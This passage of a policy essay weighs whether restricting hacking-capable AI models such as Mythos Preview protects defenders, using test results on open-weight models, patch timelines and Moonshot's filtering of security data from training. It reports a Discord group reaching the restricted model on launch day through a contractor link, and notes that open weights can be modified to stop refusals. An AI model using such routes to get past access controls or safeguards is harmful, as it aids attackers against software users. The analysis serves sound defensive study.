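Not every defender had Mythos Preview. For a program whose maintainers were outside Project Glasswing, the race was closer to one where neither side has the model, in which the attacker is ahead. Someone else with access could still have scanned the program and reported its flaws, but the maintainers would have had to handle the reports without the model's help.

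The game's most important omission, when applied to a real restriction, is competition between AI developers. In the game, the attacker stays on the older model until the developer decides otherwise, but Anthropic controls only its own models, and a real attacker can switch to another company's.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can restrict them after release. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI matched each new open-weight model to the older closed model with the most similar performance, then counted the months between their releases.

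The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were exercises for people with some technical training, and the eight hardest would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

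The gap was wider on long attacks. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

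Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that the wider gap reflects a general weakness in open-weight models, which can look strong on narrow tests but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. AISI is more cautious, since it used only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

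AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It warned that the estimate could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured.

The first evidence suggested that a restriction could protect defenders for a long time. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. British and American government testers gave it the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and it did not use any of them successfully to run its own code, whereas the best closed models did so with 20 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American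 models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

The Decoder suggested that the weak results might be due to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Fable's classifiers block requests about hacking, so a model trained on its answers would pick up its coding skill but learn little about exploits. If that is what happened, safeguards slow down competitors who copy a model as well as stopping individual attackers.

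Any such delay was short. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. The lag was again between four and five months.

AISI built new simulated networks for this comparison, with stronger security than its old ones. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the most difficult network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each of its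 successful attacks cost about $42.

These numbers are too small to show which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders. The test also provides little evidence about the models' ability to discover unknown flaws, where Mythos 5 might still be ahead. But the results fit the other evidence from autumn, including GLM-5.3's exploits against Firefox.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights also fits the forecasts from spring. They came out in the month IAPS had predicted for a comparable Chinese model, and less than three weeks before the earliest date Cheng and colleagues had given for wide availability.

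### How long the lead on Mythos Preview lasted

Some outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview despite the restriction. Members of a group on Discord, a chat service, told Bloomberg that they got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Tech Brew (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from details that had leaked earlier. The group reportedly used the model continuously for more than two weeks, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

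A few curious people with access are much less dangerous than a public release. But if they could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might have done so too, and it would have kept that secret. The restriction probably protected defenders better against ordinary criminals than against the most capable attackers.

Other American companies caught up quickly. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already available to everyone. By the time of the Kimi K3 tests, four closed models on general release had completed The Last Ones, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

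How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos depends on the test. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described it as nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs, but it was far behind on ExploitBench. Attackers also had to get past the public version's safeguards to build exploits with it.

AISI thinks hacking skills like GPT-5.5's increasingly arise as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working more independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Carlini and colleagues had described Mythos Preview's skill in the same way. If they are right, every company that builds a better coding model will also build a better hacking model, even if it doesn't intend to.

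| Event | Days after 7 April | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| A Discord group gets into Mythos Preview | 0 | The model itself, but only for a few people |
| AISI finds GPT-5.5 comparable | 23 | A similar model behind safeguards |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 63 | A newer Anthropic model behind safeguards |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 210 | A comparable model with no safeguards that its developer can enforce |

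Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, but its release did not end the restriction on hacking. Bloomberg reported it under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the restriction had ended then, it would have lasted 63 days, compared with 168 days in the game. Sixty-three days equals nine weekly rounds, which is at the bottom of the range for a single flaw and less than a defender needs, on average, to ship one patch.

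An attacker who couldn't get past safeguards or into a restricted system therefore had to wait closer to seven months than two. An attacker who could do either had to wait much less. Because the delay differs between attackers, a developer planning a restriction has to decide which ones it hopes to delay.

### Removing hacking skill from an open-weight model

A company that publishes a model's weights can't vet users, watch for misuse or withdraw the model later. Users can also modify the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publication by changing what the model learned.

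Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploits as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

A test compared the released version with one that had trained on all the data. It used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard defences switched on. Each version got the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing. The full version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

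Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the cut removed about a sixth of the improvement. AISI's December result confirms that much of the improvement remained.

The experiment suggests that filtering can't remove much hacking skill from a model that writes excellent code, at least when the company starts from an existing model and filters only the later stages of training. Filtering from the start of training might remove more. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the missing skill by training the model on security exercises.

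Competition also limits the benefit. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. V4.1-Flash is better at building exploits than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but worse than the full version. Moonshot thus avoided giving attackers a stronger open-weight model than they already had. This matches its stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

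Moonshot's other standard could be more useful to defenders. Maier reports that, according to the company, Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer released only models that met this standard, defenders could count on at least 13 weeks between a closed model's release and an open-weight equal. For now, it is one company's description of one release, based on a private test.

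Governments may also try to lengthen the gap. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft rules were still open for comment when AsiaOne described them. If the final rules covered published weights, they could delay foreign attackers more than Moonshot's filtering did, but they would not hinder attackers in China.

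### Whether a short lead is worth having

One could conclude from this that restricting a model is futile. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the first day, a rival had a similar model within a month, and by November anyone could download one. By then, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If attackers get the capability anyway while most of the flaws remain, the restriction mainly inconveniences the defenders without access.

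The alternative is to treat the time as scarce and plan how to use it. If users patch a flaw by November, a criminal running Kimi K3.1 Pro can't exploit it on their machines. Some companies clearly did use the time, since the Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled. A short restriction also harms excluded defenders less than a long one, because they can soon use a similar model. Moonshot uses this point to argue for open weights, which can help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

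The game's average rates suggest that a defender with Mythos Preview needs roughly 10 weeks to ship a patch and users need another 9 to install it everywhere, for a total of about 19 weeks. AISI estimates the lead at four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks. A lead near the top of that range is long enough if defenders start looking for a flaw at once, but a lead of 17 or 18 weeks is not. If they start halfway through, even 30 weeks is too short. At these average rates, a patch that defenders began work on after late June would not have reached every user before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

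This favours the second view, but only if defenders spend the first weeks on the right work. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saves the defender in the game 3 weeks per flaw. Installing patches in 3 weeks instead of 9 would save 6. Landolt and colleagues also found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected defenders' losses more than the speed of finding flaws did. A programme that gives companies a powerful model and measures its success by the number of flaws found may be focusing on a step that matters less.

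The argument that restricting a model is futile becomes much stronger once an equally capable open-weight model exists. By December, keeping Mythos 5 from the public did little to stop attackers who only wanted to break into small company networks, because Kimi K3.1 Pro could do that equally well. Restricting a more capable model, such as one that can get through AISI's hardest network, still keeps that additional capability from attackers.

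A developer that wants to preserve the lead therefore has to restrict each new generation but can relax the rules for older ones. The game gives some reason to think this could work, because defenders' losses depended on the gap between the two sides' models. Attacks became more frequent when both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, but defenders' losses barely changed. Losses fell by more than a quarter when the attacker stayed one generation behind. However, Landolt and colleagues did not study repeated releases, and in practice each release would add flaws to a queue that maintainers have not yet cleared.

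Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. Owners of slow-changing equipment can plan for that date. A hospital that updates its scanners once a year can't rely on a lead of four to seven months, so it needs other protection by 2027, such as disconnecting the scanners from the internet.
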